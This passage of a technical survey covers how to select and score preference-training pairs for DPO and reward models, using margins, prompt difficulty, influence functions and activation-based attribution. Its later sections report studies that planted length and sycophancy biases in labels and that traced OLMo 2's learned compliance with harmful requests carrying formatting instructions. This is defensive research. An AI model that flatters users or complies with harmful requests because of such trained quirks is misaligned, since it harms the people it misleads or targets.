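When an oracle scores the responses, a narrow gap means they really are of similar quality, so bad scoring alone doesn't explain the weakness of near ties. But this experiment doesn't test whether to keep pairs that are hard only for the language model, such as the pair of proofs, which counts as easy here because its oracle gap is wide.

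Prompts can also be difficult, regardless of the gap between their responses. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied training in which a model writes five answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains on that pair. They measured a prompt's difficulty by the average reward of ten sampled answers, where a low average meant a hard prompt.

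Tulu 3 reached a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 24.2 per cent when trained on the hardest quarter of UltraFeedback prompts, and 29.5 per cent when trained on the same number of prompts from the rest. The gap was smaller for a Mistral model, at 26.0 and 28.6 per cent, and almost disappeared for a stronger Llama model, at 34.3 and 34.8 per cent.

On AlpacaEval 2, Tulu 3 scored 38.9 per cent when trained on only the easiest 30 per cent of prompts, compared with 34.4 on all prompts and 33.5 on a random 30 per cent. This may overstate the gain, because 30 per cent proved the best share on that same benchmark. On Arena-Hard, training on the easiest 30 per cent beat training on the full dataset by only 1.3 points, but beat training on the random subset by 6.0.

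Xiao and colleagues also tried to make the hard prompts useful by finding better responses to use as the chosen ones. Picking the best of 20 answers instead of 5 did not help. Taking the chosen responses from a 70-billion-parameter model left the win rate unchanged in one version and cut it to 26.1 per cent in another. They took these failures as evidence of limited model capacity. But the failure with the 70-billion-parameter model's responses may also have happened because the trained model learned their style, as in the similar collapse He and colleagues saw.

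*Hard* has another meaning in *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025), which studies GRPO with a limited annotation budget. A prompt is hard there if the base model often answers it wrongly. Training on hard prompts gave relative improvements up to 23.5 per cent larger than training on easy ones. GRPO learns from differences within a group of answers, so the model learns nothing from a prompt it always or never answers correctly. The result therefore supports choosing hard prompts that the model sometimes answers correctly, and it doesn't conflict with evidence that near ties make poor preference pairs.

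### What reconciles the results

The six main studies of pair selection differ in what they measure, which model supplies the measurement and how much they keep.

| Study | Score | Where the score comes from | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Held-out DPO loss | The model to be tuned, trained on other pairs from the dataset | Easiest 50% |
| Deng and colleagues | External and implicit margins | A public reward model and a small model trained on 2,000 of the pairs | Widest 10% |
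| Lin and colleagues | Absolute external margin | A reward model trained on the same dataset | Widest 40–60% |
| Wibisono and colleagues | External margin | An oracle | Widest 20% |
| Huang and colleagues | External minus implicit margin | A public reward model and the untuned model | Highest 40% |
| Qi and colleagues | Signed implicit margin | A separate model already tuned on preferences | Lowest 10% |

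The most important difference between the two methods is when they measure the implicit margin. Before training, a small margin means that the model has something left to learn from the pair, which is a reason to keep it. After training on other pairs, a small or negative margin means that those pairs did not teach the model to agree with this pair's label, which is a reason to be suspicious of the pair. Huang and colleagues prefer small margins before training, and Gao and colleagues prefer large ones after it, so a pair whose margin is small before training and large afterwards would satisfy both methods.

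Qi and colleagues' method is harder to reconcile with the rest, because it measures the margin after training and still keeps the pairs with the lowest values. Deng and colleagues found pairs at that end of the ranking very harmful. The scoring models' training data may explain the difference. Deng and colleagues trained their small model on the dataset being scored, so a strongly negative margin marks a label that contradicts the dataset's usual pattern. Qi and colleagues' model learned its preferences from other data, so a negative margin may mean either that the label is wrong or that the dataset contains a preference the model never learned. Having people relabel a few hundred of the selected pairs would show which is more common.

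Label noise limits what any method that favours hard pairs can achieve, so keeping hard pairs is much riskier when the data is noisy. Suppose a developer keeps the tenth of a dataset with the lowest signed margins. If 2 per cent of all labels are wrong, at most a fifth of the selected pairs can be mislabelled, but if 20 per cent are wrong, all of them could be.

How much to keep also depends on whether the developer starts from the easy pairs or the hard ones. The SHP results suggest that keeping only the hardest few per cent leaves a higher share of wrong labels, while keeping only the easiest few per cent risks filling the dataset with variations on the hyena question. Lin and colleagues saw performance fall when they kept less than about half of HH-RLHF, and they suspect that the reward model had learned an oversimplified preference. Yet BeeS worked well with a tenth of UltraFeedback,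 so no single percentage suits every method and dataset.

The evidence on model ability is more consistent. Gao and colleagues' larger models could use more of the hard pairs, and Xiao and colleagues' strongest model lost almost nothing on hard prompts. Wibisono and colleagues found that easy pairs helped small models most, and BeeS produced its smallest length-corrected gain on the largest model tested. The largest model with a stated size in these comparisons has 14 billion parameters, so the case for removing hard pairs from a much larger model's data is weak. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* makes the general point that a pair that helps one model may harm another.

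Which pairs to keep also depends on the training method. In *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024), DPO reached a reward of 1.907 with 20,000 easy pairs from HH-RLHF and 1.859 with all 80,000, but reinforcement learning did best with the prompts from the full set. Reinforcement learning uses only the prompts and generates its own responses, so a pair that is useless for DPO can still supply a useful prompt.

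Pang and colleagues found something similar when they changed how they trained on UltraFeedback's near ties. DPO can lower the probability of both responses in such pairs, because its loss depends only on the difference between them. The same pairs improved the model when they used supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response alone.

### A rule for choosing

The whole rule is untested, but each part follows from the results above:

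1. Set aside near ties and pairs whose labels a trusted outside scorer rejects.
2. From the rest, prefer pairs that the starting model can't yet rank but that a copy trained on other pairs ranks correctly.
3. If the copy also fails, check the label. When it is right, keep the pair for a larger model, or keep it now if it belongs to a rare slice with few similar pairs to learn from.
4. If there is only enough money for one score, use the signed external margin and start by keeping the widest half. Keep more for a stronger model.

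## Scoring pairs by their influence on the trained model

Margins and held-out losses are indirect signs that a pair is useful. A direct test would be to train the model with and without the pair and compare the two models' losses on a validation set (held-out pairs that the developer trusts). Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining. If the validation loss is higher without the pair, the pair was helping.

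This test is impractical for a whole dataset. The experiments in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* used 48,908 training pairs from UltraFeedback. Leaving out each pair in turn would take 48,909 training runs, including one on the full set, or more than five years at an hour per run. A single pair also changes the result so little that random variation between runs would probably hide the effect.

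An influence function estimates how removing a training example would change a model, without retraining it. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this tool from statistics to modern machine learning.

### From retraining to a formula

Suppose training has found the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ pairs. Now add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to the loss of one pair, $d$. At the new minimum, $\theta_\epsilon$, the gradient is again zero:

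$$\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\, \nabla \ell(\theta_\epsilon; d) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, shows how fast the parameters move:

$$H\, \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell(d) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. One pair can barely move the parameters in a direction where the loss curves sharply, because the other pairs keep them near their current values. The same push moves them much further in a direction where the curve is shallow.

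Removing a pair means setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$. By the chain rule, the validation loss then rises by about $I(d)/n$, where

$$I(d) = \nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d)$$

A pair with a positive score helps, and one with a negative score does harm. (Koh and Liang, like several later papers, use the opposite sign.)

For DPO, write $u(d)$ for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus that of the rejected one. Inserting the DPO gradient gives

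$$I(d) = \beta^2\, \sigma(-m)\; \bar u^{\top} H^{-1} u(d), \qquad \bar u = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{j \in V} \sigma(-m_j)\, u(j)$$

where $V$ is the validation set. The vector $\bar u$ is the average direction in which the validation pairs push the model, with most weight on those it ranks wrongly. A pair scores highly if the model has not yet learned it and its update points the same way as $\bar u$, after the correction for curvature.

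Unlike gradient size, this score can distinguish a good pair the model hasn't learned yet from a pair with swapped labels. Swapping the labels reverses $u(d)$, so the good pair should have a positive score and the swapped pair a negative one.

### An example with two parameters

Suppose a reward model adds $a$ points if a response is accurate and $b$ points if it is the longer one in its pair. The model trains on 100 pairs. In 80 of them the responses differ only in accuracy, and 64 labels favour the accurate one. In the other 20 they differ only in length, and 12 labels favour the longer one. Training matches the model's predicted probabilities to these shares, so $\sigma(a) = 0.8$ and $\sigma(b) = 0.6$, which gives $a = 1.39$ and $b = 0.41$.

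The Hessian has no off-diagonal terms here, because no pair involves both features. Its diagonal entries are $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.128$ for accuracy and $0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.048$ for length.

The validation set is a single pair in which a short, accurate response beats a long, inaccurate one. Its margin is $a - b = 0.98$ and its weight is 0.273, so its gradient is $(-0.273, 0.273)$. Raising $a$ or lowering $b$ would reduce the validation loss.

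A training pair that favours the accurate response has a weight of 0.2 and a gradient of $(-0.2, 0)$. Its influence is $(-0.273)(-0.2)/0.128 = 0.43$, so it helps the model. A pair that favours the longer response has a gradient of $(0, -0.4)$ and an influence of $(0.273)(-0.4)/0.048 = -2.27$, so it harms the model. The table also includes a mislabelled accuracy pair and compares all three predictions with the results of exact retraining, which is easy in a model this small.

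| Training pair | Influence | Predicted change in validation loss if removed | Actual change | Score without the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate response chosen | 0.43 | +0.0043 | +0.0043 | 0.05 |
| Longer response chosen | −2.27 | −0.0227 | −0.0230 | −0.11 |
| Inaccurate response chosen | −1.70 | −0.0170 | −0.0172 | −0.22 |

Leaving out the Hessian reverses the order of the two harmful pairs. The mislabelled accuracy pair has the larger gradient, but a single length pair moves the model further because only 19 other pairs help determine $b$, while 79 others help determine $a$.

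### Approximations for large models

A language model's Hessian is far too big to store. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) makes it smaller with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original parameters. This left about 1.2 million trainable parameters in a model of 1 billion, but the Hessian for those parameters still has 1.4 trillion entries.

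The conjugate gradient method avoids building the matrix. The task is to find the vector $x$ that satisfies $Hx = \nabla L_{\text{val}}$, and this $x$ also minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, x^{\top} H x - \nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, x$$

The method approaches the minimum in steps, and each step requires only the product of $H$ with one vector. For a single training example, computing that product takes about as long as computing a gradient. Once $x$ is known, a pair's influence is the dot product of $x$ with that pair's gradient, so the equation doesn't have to be solved again for each pair. Most users also add a small constant, called damping, to the diagonal of $H$ so that the equation has a stable solution.

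The approximation that needs the least compute replaces $H$ with the identity matrix, which treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. Influence then reduces to the dot product of the training and validation gradients, as in the last column of the table. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) notes that most recent work on language models uses gradient-based scores.

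The derivation of influence functions also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction, and neither holds for a typical language model. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that influence estimates for neural networks often predict the results of leave-one-out retraining badly. They are much better at predicting the effect of changing a pair's weight while a penalty keeps the model close to its current parameters and predictions.

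In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) report that influence also fades as training goes on, but that a few training steps on the influential examples could still correct particular errors. Many users skip the convergence requirement. For example, *ZOIF* (2026), which estimates influence without backpropagating gradients, scores examples at the pretrained checkpoint and uses the result as a local proxy.

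Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions don't work in most settings. They fine-tuned chat models on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then checked whether the example with the most influence on a harmful answer was harmful. When half the data was harmful, three influence methods picked a harmful example 92.5 to 95 per cent of the time for a Llama 2 model. When only 8 per cent was harmful, none did so more than 7.3 per cent of the time, while matching examples by the model's internal activations did so 97.7 per cent of the time.

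This result is worrying for pruning, because bad pairs are usually a minority too. But ranking pairs by their average effect on a validation set is a different task from tracing one answer to its source, and averaging may cancel out some of the estimation errors.

### A small gain from pruning a reward model's data

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tested the averaged version on TL;DR. To save computation, they kept about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and discarded the original posts. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as a reward model. They then used conjugate gradient to compute each training pair's influence on 100 random validation pairs, and averaged the scores. Finally, they removed the most harmful pairs and retrained from the original checkpoint.

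Removing 10 per cent of the pairs gave the largest gain in accuracy, 1.5 per cent, which was not statistically significant with 1,000 test pairs. The gain was still larger than that from removing a random 10 per cent or using gradient similarity, the version with an identity Hessian. Gradient similarity was about as good as random removal at finding harmful pairs.

The two influence scores largely agreed on which pairs were worst, so the difference between their results is puzzling. If they removed mostly the same pairs, that difference could easily be noise. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that the loss has sharper curvature around harmful pairs, but they call this speculation.

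The scores did contain some information. Removing the 30 per cent of pairs ranked most helpful by gradient similarity reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, and doing the same with conjugate-gradient influence reduced it to about 56 per cent. The small gain from removing harmful pairs may also reflect the unusual dataset, which leaves out the original posts. Without them, a reward model has no basis for assessing whether a summary is accurate, so many correct labels would look arbitrary.

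### Finding biased labels

Influence has given clearer results when the validation set targets a particular fault. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) planted two labeller biases in samples of 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. For length bias, they flipped 6.56 per cent of the labels to favour longer responses. For sycophancy, they flipped 4.17 per cent to favour responses that flattered or agreed with the user. They then trained 8-billion-parameter reward models and looked for the flipped pairs.

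The validation sets contained counterexamples to each bias. One had 2,629 pairs in which the shorter response won, and the other had 171 in which the less sycophantic response won. The measure of success was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair has a more harmful score than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | AUC, length bias | AUC, sycophancy bias |
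|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Distance from validation pairs in the model's activations (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |

The activation measure performed much worse than influence. Li and colleagues found the reverse, though they used a different measure on a different task. Influence also detected more flipped pairs than GPT-4o at the same false alarm rate.

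A detector with an AUC of 0.8 still raises many false alarms when errors are rare. To catch 80 per cent of the length flips, the detector also has to flag 34 per cent of the other pairs. In this dataset, it would flag about 790 flipped pairs and 4,700 others, so only one flagged pair in seven is a planted error.

Some of the others may have been wrong from the start. Min and colleagues repeated the procedure on the original labels and had people judge the 100 most harmful pairs without seeing those labels. With the length validation set, the judges disagreed with 47 labels, agreed with 38 and called 15 ties. They disagreed with only 13 labels in a random sample of 100 pairs. With the sycophancy validation set, they disagreed with 55 labels, compared with 33 in a random sample. The method is good at choosing pairs for people to check, but deleting everything it flags would remove many sound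 labels.

Correcting one bias can also introduce its opposite. In the length experiment, Min and colleagues flipped the most harmful 9.84 per cent of labels and retrained the model. The table compares accuracy on validation pairs won by the shorter response with accuracy on those won by the longer one.

| Training labels | Shorter response won | Longer response won |
|---|---|---|
| With planted length bias | 49.9% | 44.9% |
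| After flipping harmful labels | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| Original, without planted bias | 58.5% | 41.8% |

Overall accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind, went from about 47 to 49 per cent, which is no better than guessing. It was also about 49 per cent with the original labels. Flipping labels mostly changed which pairs the reward model ranked correctly.

Min and colleagues made the scores practical to compute by compressing each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, compression took 11.1 hours and scoring took another 92 seconds. DataInf, the approximation they built on, took 28.8 hours.

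In a simulation, they also used influence to advise annotators. An expert labelled 432 pairs and a novice labelled 8,218, each giving different weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. New weights, fitted to separate the novice's helpful labels from the harmful ones, raised the novice's agreement with the expert by 15.8 percentage points from about 73 per cent. The reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 points.

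### Why middling scores trained best

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* reports that the pairs with the highest influence scores don't make the best training set, so influence is an imperfect measure of a pair's value. The researchers used DPO to train a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. After each pass through the data, they scored every training pair against 3,000 validation pairs, using the identity approximation. They then split the pairs into three equal groups by score, continued training on each group separately, and tracked the results on 300 test pairs.

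- With the lowest-scoring third, test loss rose and the average test margin fell below zero.
- With the middle third, test loss fell steadily and margins grew.
- With the highest-scoring third, margins kept growing but test loss fell at first and then rose.

Loss and average margin can rise together if the margins of a few pairs grow a lot while most shrink. Suppose ten test pairs all have a margin of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.47. If two of them rise to 10 and the other eight fall to −0.5, the average margin rises to 1.6 and the average loss rises to 0.78. The researchers conclude that the model overfits to a narrow set of preferences.

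The proposed remedy, the truncated influence function, keeps only pairs whose scores fall between a lower and an upper cut-off. The stated reason is that noise in the validation labels makes extreme scores less reliable, but this explains only part of the result. If the errors are all of similar size, the pairs with the highest measured scores should still be the most useful on average, though by less than the scores suggest.

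Another explanation is that influence estimates the effect of changing one pair's weight while the rest of the dataset stays fixed. It doesn't predict the effect of training only on high-scoring pairs, many of which may change the model in similar ways. Pairs the model has already learned also fall in the middle third because their gradient weight is close to zero, and they may do no harm when mixed with more informative pairs.

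### Two cheaper proxies

Scoring those 5,000 pairs for the Llama model on one H100, a high-end processor, took almost ten hours. At the same rate, scoring all 48,908 training pairs against the full validation set of 12,227 would take about three days, and a larger model would take longer. The researchers therefore looked for substitutes that need only forward passes, in which the model computes probabilities but no gradients.

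One substitute is the loss difference. It requires an auxiliary model, made by training the current model further on the validation set:

$$\text{LossDiff}(d) = \ell(\theta; d) - \ell(\theta_{\text{val}}; d)$$

If learning from the validation set also makes the model better at pair $d$, the two agree. Suppose the extra training is a single step of size $\eta$, so $\theta_{\text{val}} = \theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{val}}$. To first order,

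$$\text{LossDiff}(d) \approx \eta\, \nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, \nabla \ell(d)$$

which is $\eta$ times the influence with an identity Hessian. Real training takes many steps, so the match is looser in practice. The correlation with influence was 0.77 for the Qwen model.

The other substitute is the implicit margin, which had a correlation of 0.67 with influence for the Llama model. The correlation is likely positive because pairs with strongly negative margins have a large gradient weight and tend to oppose the validation set, which makes their influence very negative, while well-learned pairs have a small weight and influence near zero. After five passes through the data, the correlation had dropped to 0.06, probably because the model had memorised many of the labels, so the margin needs to be computed from an early checkpoint.

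The combined rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps a pair only if both proxies are in their middle range:

1. Train the model on the training set for a short time, such as one pass.
2. Train a copy further on the validation set.
3. Compute both proxies for every training pair.
4. Drop the pairs at either extreme of either proxy, and retrain on the rest.

With the proxies, scoring the 5,000 pairs took five minutes instead of ten hours, not counting the training in the first two steps. For a small Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the proxies selected data about as good as the full influence calculation did, with AlpacaEval win rates of 85.2 per cent for the proxies and 86.2 per cent for the full calculation.

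### Results with about half the data

The main experiments used UltraFeedback, with a fifth of the data set aside for validation. The next table shows each model's AlpacaEval win rate after DPO against its own version from before preference training, so 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

| Model | Pairs kept | All pairs | Random subset | Chosen by a reward model | LossDiff-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
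| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 78.4% | 75.9% | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 63.9% | 64.1% | 69.4% | 71.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 64% | 67.1% | 64.0% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 52% | 66.2% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 76.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 56% | 73.5% | 76.6% | 80.6% | 85.2% |

The gains over full-data training are 8 to 12 points, and the random subsets show that training on less data doesn't explain them. The gains over external margins are smaller, at 2 to 6 points. For the Qwen model, the alignment potential score from Huang and colleagues did about as well, at 71.1 per cent.

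The researchers also trained models on only the pairs that LossDiff-IRM had dropped. The Llama model's win rate was 61.2 per cent and the Qwen model's was 58.3 per cent. On Vicuna-Bench, a set of 80 questions, the Qwen model's win rate was 46.9 per cent, slightly worse than before preference training.

The dropped set is smaller than the selected one, which might explain some of the gap. But the researchers also trained on the validation set alone, an even smaller and roughly representative sample of UltraFeedback, and got 73.3 per cent with Llama and 67.8 per cent with Qwen. The dropped pairs are therefore much worse than average for these models, though training on them still improved both models' AlpacaEval results. The dropped set also mixes pairs from both scoring extremes, so the experiment can't show whether the highest-scoring pairs should have been dropped.

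### One pair, different models

A pair's influence depends on the model's gradients and on what the model has already learned, so it should vary between models. The selections for the Pythia models overlapped more with each other than with those for Llama or Qwen. This is consistent with a difference between model families, but the training methods also differed. Llama and Qwen were trained using LoRA and a learning rate of 0.0002, while the Pythia models had all their parameters updated at a learning rate 400 times lower.

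When the researchers chose a fixed 64 per cent of the pairs by GPT-4's scores, the Llama model's win rate on Vicuna-Bench rose from 73.8 to 80.3 per cent, but the Qwen model's fell from 62.1 to 52.2 per cent. These figures are rough because Vicuna-Bench has only 80 questions. On AlpacaEval, the same selection raised Llama's result by almost 3 points and left Qwen's unchanged.

A stronger test would be to train Llama on the pairs selected for Qwen, and Qwen on the pairs selected for Llama. If each model did best with its own selection, developers would need to score the data again for every new model. If not, they could score it once with a small model and reuse the scores.

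### The validation set decides what counts as useful

In the two-parameter example, the training pair that favoured the longer response scored −2.27 because the validation pair favoured the shorter one. If the accurate response in the validation pair were the longer one instead, the same training pair would score +1.19 with no change to the model.

Min and colleagues saw the same reversal in real data. When they replaced validation pairs where the shorter response won with pairs where the longer one won, the AUC for finding length bias fell from 0.80 to 0.20. The scores now ranked most flipped pairs as more helpful than unflipped ones. Validation pairs from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, gave an AUC of 0.62 even though the shorter response won in all of them.

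The validation set's size matters much less than its content. About 50 validation pairs were enough to detect either bias. Similarly, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which studied models fine-tuned on harmful advice, found nearly the same ranking of training examples with 22 evaluation questions as with all 44. Adding 10,000 pairs from other datasets to the UltraFeedback validation set did not consistently help LossDiff-IRM.

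Random errors in the validation labels also do limited damage. The LossDiff-IRM paper flipped between 10 and 40 per cent of the labels and repeated the selection. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates.

| Validation labels flipped | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| 10% | 86.0% | 68.8% |
| 20% | 81.3% | 69.6% |
| 30% | 82.0% | 69.2% |
| 40% | 80.4% | 68.4% |
| No selection (all training pairs) | 78.4% | 63.9% |

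The gains probably survive because random flips weaken the average validation gradient without reversing it, as they do with training labels, and averaging over more than 12,000 validation pairs removes much of the random variation. The implicit margin doesn't use the validation set, but it can't explain why the gains survive, because selecting by that margin alone gave both models smaller gains than they kept here.

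A shared bias is more dangerous because it does change the direction. This experiment couldn't reveal one, since GPT-4 had scored both the training and the validation pairs. Any preference GPT-4 has for a certain style would make pairs in that style look useful. A developer who wants to avoid the dataset's biases needs validation labels from another source. Those labels must also cover every slice that matters, because training pairs from a slice missing from the validation set are scored only by their effect on the other slices.

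Validation loss is only a proxy for the quality of the final model, as the weak link between ranking accuracy and summary quality in DPO showed. The connection is less direct for a reward model, because its flaws may appear only after strong optimisation has produced unusual responses. None of the three pruning and detection studies measured a pair's influence on gold reward at different optimisation strengths. Including responses from heavily optimised models in the validation set might help detect these flaws.

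In reinforcement learning, removing one example also changes the responses the model later samples and trains on. *RL-IF* (2026) derives an estimate that includes this effect, but its practical filter leaves out the effect on sampling. The reinforcement learning filter in *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) is also sensitive to the quality of its validation set.

### Whether the cut-offs carry over

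For the 8-billion-parameter models, LossDiff-IRM drops the top and bottom 10 per cent of pairs on each proxy. The researchers tuned these percentages by trying cuts of 0, 10, 20 and 30 per cent from each end, and found that results generally improved and then got worse as the cuts grew. They reported this search on the same four benchmarks as the main results, so the gains may be somewhat inflated.

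All the selection experiments used UltraFeedback as training data, and other datasets will probably need different cut-offs, because a percentile cut removes the same share of pairs however many labels are wrong. If 30 per cent of the labels are wrong, removing the lowest-scoring tenth will leave most of the mislabelled pairs in the dataset. Removing 36 per cent of a carefully checked dataset would mostly discard good pairs.

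The upper cut-off is harder to justify than the lower one. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias found that removing the most helpful 30 per cent of pairs badly damaged their reward model, whereas LossDiff-IRM removes a smaller share from the top and the trained models improve. Both results could be right, because the studies used different training methods, datasets and cut-offs. A developer with new data can decide whether to use an upper cut-off by training one model without the lowest-scoring pairs and another without either extreme, then comparing them on prompts that were not used to set the cut-offs.

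## Finding pairs that teach unwanted behaviour

A pair can have a clear label, a wide margin and suitable difficulty, and still teach the model something its developer doesn't want. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example from the training data of OLMo 2, an open family of language models. The prompt asks for a comic trading card that shows a real American football player in a humiliating scene. The chosen response provides it in vivid detail, and the rejected one refuses. A judge that rewards following instructions would probably score this pair highly.

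A single quality score can't reveal the problem, because it combines every difference between two responses into one number. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, write the reward as a sum over separate concepts:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i \log c_i(x,y)$$

Here $c_i$ measures how strongly the response expresses concept $i$. Suppose a pair's margin of 5 consists of 3 for following instructions, 1 for detail and 1 for going along with a harmful request. A margin filter would treat this pair the same as one that reaches 5 without any harmful compliance. To tell them apart, a developer has to check which behaviours each pair teaches the model.

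Influence scores can be used to find pairs that teach an unwanted behaviour if the validation set targets that behaviour, as in the search for length bias, but computing them requires a gradient for every pair. Xiao and Aranguri's method compares the model's internal activations instead.

### Matching pairs to a change in behaviour

Xiao and Aranguri compared the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models from just before and just after DPO, both of which the developers had published. They found that DPO had made the model comply with some harmful requests, but only if the prompt also contained a formatting instruction. When they asked for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor, the later model complied in 95 per cent of attempts. It always refused the same request without the word limit, and the earlier model refused both versions.

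They traced the behaviour to its training pairs as follows:

1. Collect prompts that show the change. Another language model wrote 8,000 harmful requests. Xiao and Aranguri kept the 150 that drew harmful answers only from the DPO model and only with a formatting instruction.
2. Compute a vector for the behaviour. For each prompt, run both models' answers through the earlier model and average its activations at one layer over all tokens. Subtract the earlier model's average from the DPO model's, then average the differences over the 150 prompts.
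3. Compute a vector for each training pair in the same way, subtracting the rejected response's activations from the chosen one's.
4. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity of the two vectors.
5. Remove the top-ranked pairs or switch their labels, and repeat DPO from the earlier model.

With $a(x,y)$ for the averaged activations, the calculation is

$$b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(x_i,y_i^{\text{after}}) - a(x_i,y_i^{\text{before}})\big], \qquad v = a(x,y_w) - a(x,y_l), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{b \cdot v}{\|b\|\,\|v\|}$$

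The score runs from −1 to 1. As with influence, switching a pair's labels changes the sign of its score. If the chosen response differs from the rejected one only in ways unrelated to the behaviour, the score should be close to zero.

A similar direction could still be a coincidence, so Xiao and Aranguri tested the behaviour vector by adding it to the earlier model's activations. The model then complied with many more harmful requests that included formatting instructions, but hardly any more that didn't. The vector therefore captured the specific behaviour and not just a general willingness to comply.

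The next table shows the results of retraining on the edited dataset, which had 378,000 pairs before editing. The reductions were measured on 120 harmful prompts with formatting instructions, taken from real conversations.

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful compliance | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Switch labels on the top 30,000 | 78% | The same, plus slightly worse results in maths |
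| Remove every pair involving four source models | 84% | No significant change in maths |

When Xiao and Aranguri removed 30,000 pairs, 8 per cent of the data, this ranking worked better than a language-model judge's toxicity scores or a gradient-based influence method. Both alternatives did better in the test that removed the fewest pairs.

Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. But the $30 excludes the first step, in which two models answered 8,000 requests 100 times each, with and without formatting instructions, and a judge scored all of the roughly 3.2 million answers. The scoring alone would cost about $2,000 at the toxicity judge's price per response. The method is cheap if a developer already has prompts that show the behaviour.

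The last row of the table depends on how the dataset was built. Twenty language models wrote the responses, and Xiao and Aranguri looked for the models whose chosen responses appeared most often among the top 3,000 pairs. Removing four of the models could discard a lot of data. If all 20 contributed equally, about 37 per cent of pairs would include a response from at least one of the four.

The ranking can't show whether a behaviour is unwanted. The preferred response in one of the five highest-ranked pairs is a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, while in one of the five lowest it is a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. Many developers would accept a model writing both the poem and the critique, so somebody should read a sample before removing or relabelling thousands of pairs.

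### The link to influence functions

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, explain why comparing activations can approximate influence. They start from the influence formula but replace the validation loss with the strength of a concept, measured as $u \cdot a(x)$ for some direction $u$ in the model's activations. With the Hessian replaced by the identity matrix, a training example's influence on the concept becomes

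$$u^{\top} J_{\text{test}}\, J_{\text{train}}^{\top}\, g$$

where each $J$ contains the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, and $g$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. Treating the product of the two $J$ matrices as another identity matrix leaves $u^{\top} g$. Finally, they replace $g$ with the difference between the activations for the training response and those for the model's own response. Xiao and Aranguri's pair vector has the same form, with the rejected response in place of the model's own.

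These are drastic simplifications. Dropping the $J$ matrices removes all information about how a change made by one prompt carries over to another. In tests on supervised fine-tuning data, where the model learns from single responses rather than pairs, the simplified scores worked well when the training examples resembled the test questions. They were less reliable when the harmful examples were maths solutions with mistakes and the test was for malicious answers. In that case, the simplest version, which also drops the model's own response, sometimes failed completely. This version took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method.

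The simplest version did best on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of human-written conversations. Training on only the 5 per cent of examples it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on all of them and reduced a harmfulness score from about 2.3 to 0.8.

### Predicting what DPO will teach

Xiao and Aranguri could compute the behaviour vector only because DPO had already produced the behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues try to predict such changes before training. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts such as refusals or religious texts. Their main procedure has four steps:

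1. Record which features are active in each chosen and rejected response.
2. Group pairs whose responses involve similar concepts, ignoring which response won.
3. In each group, measure how much more often a feature appears in chosen responses than in rejected ones.
4. Subtract the same difference for the rest of the dataset. This matters because chosen responses may activate more features everywhere, for example by being longer.

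A second procedure groups pairs by their prompts instead, to find behaviours that the data rewards only in certain contexts.

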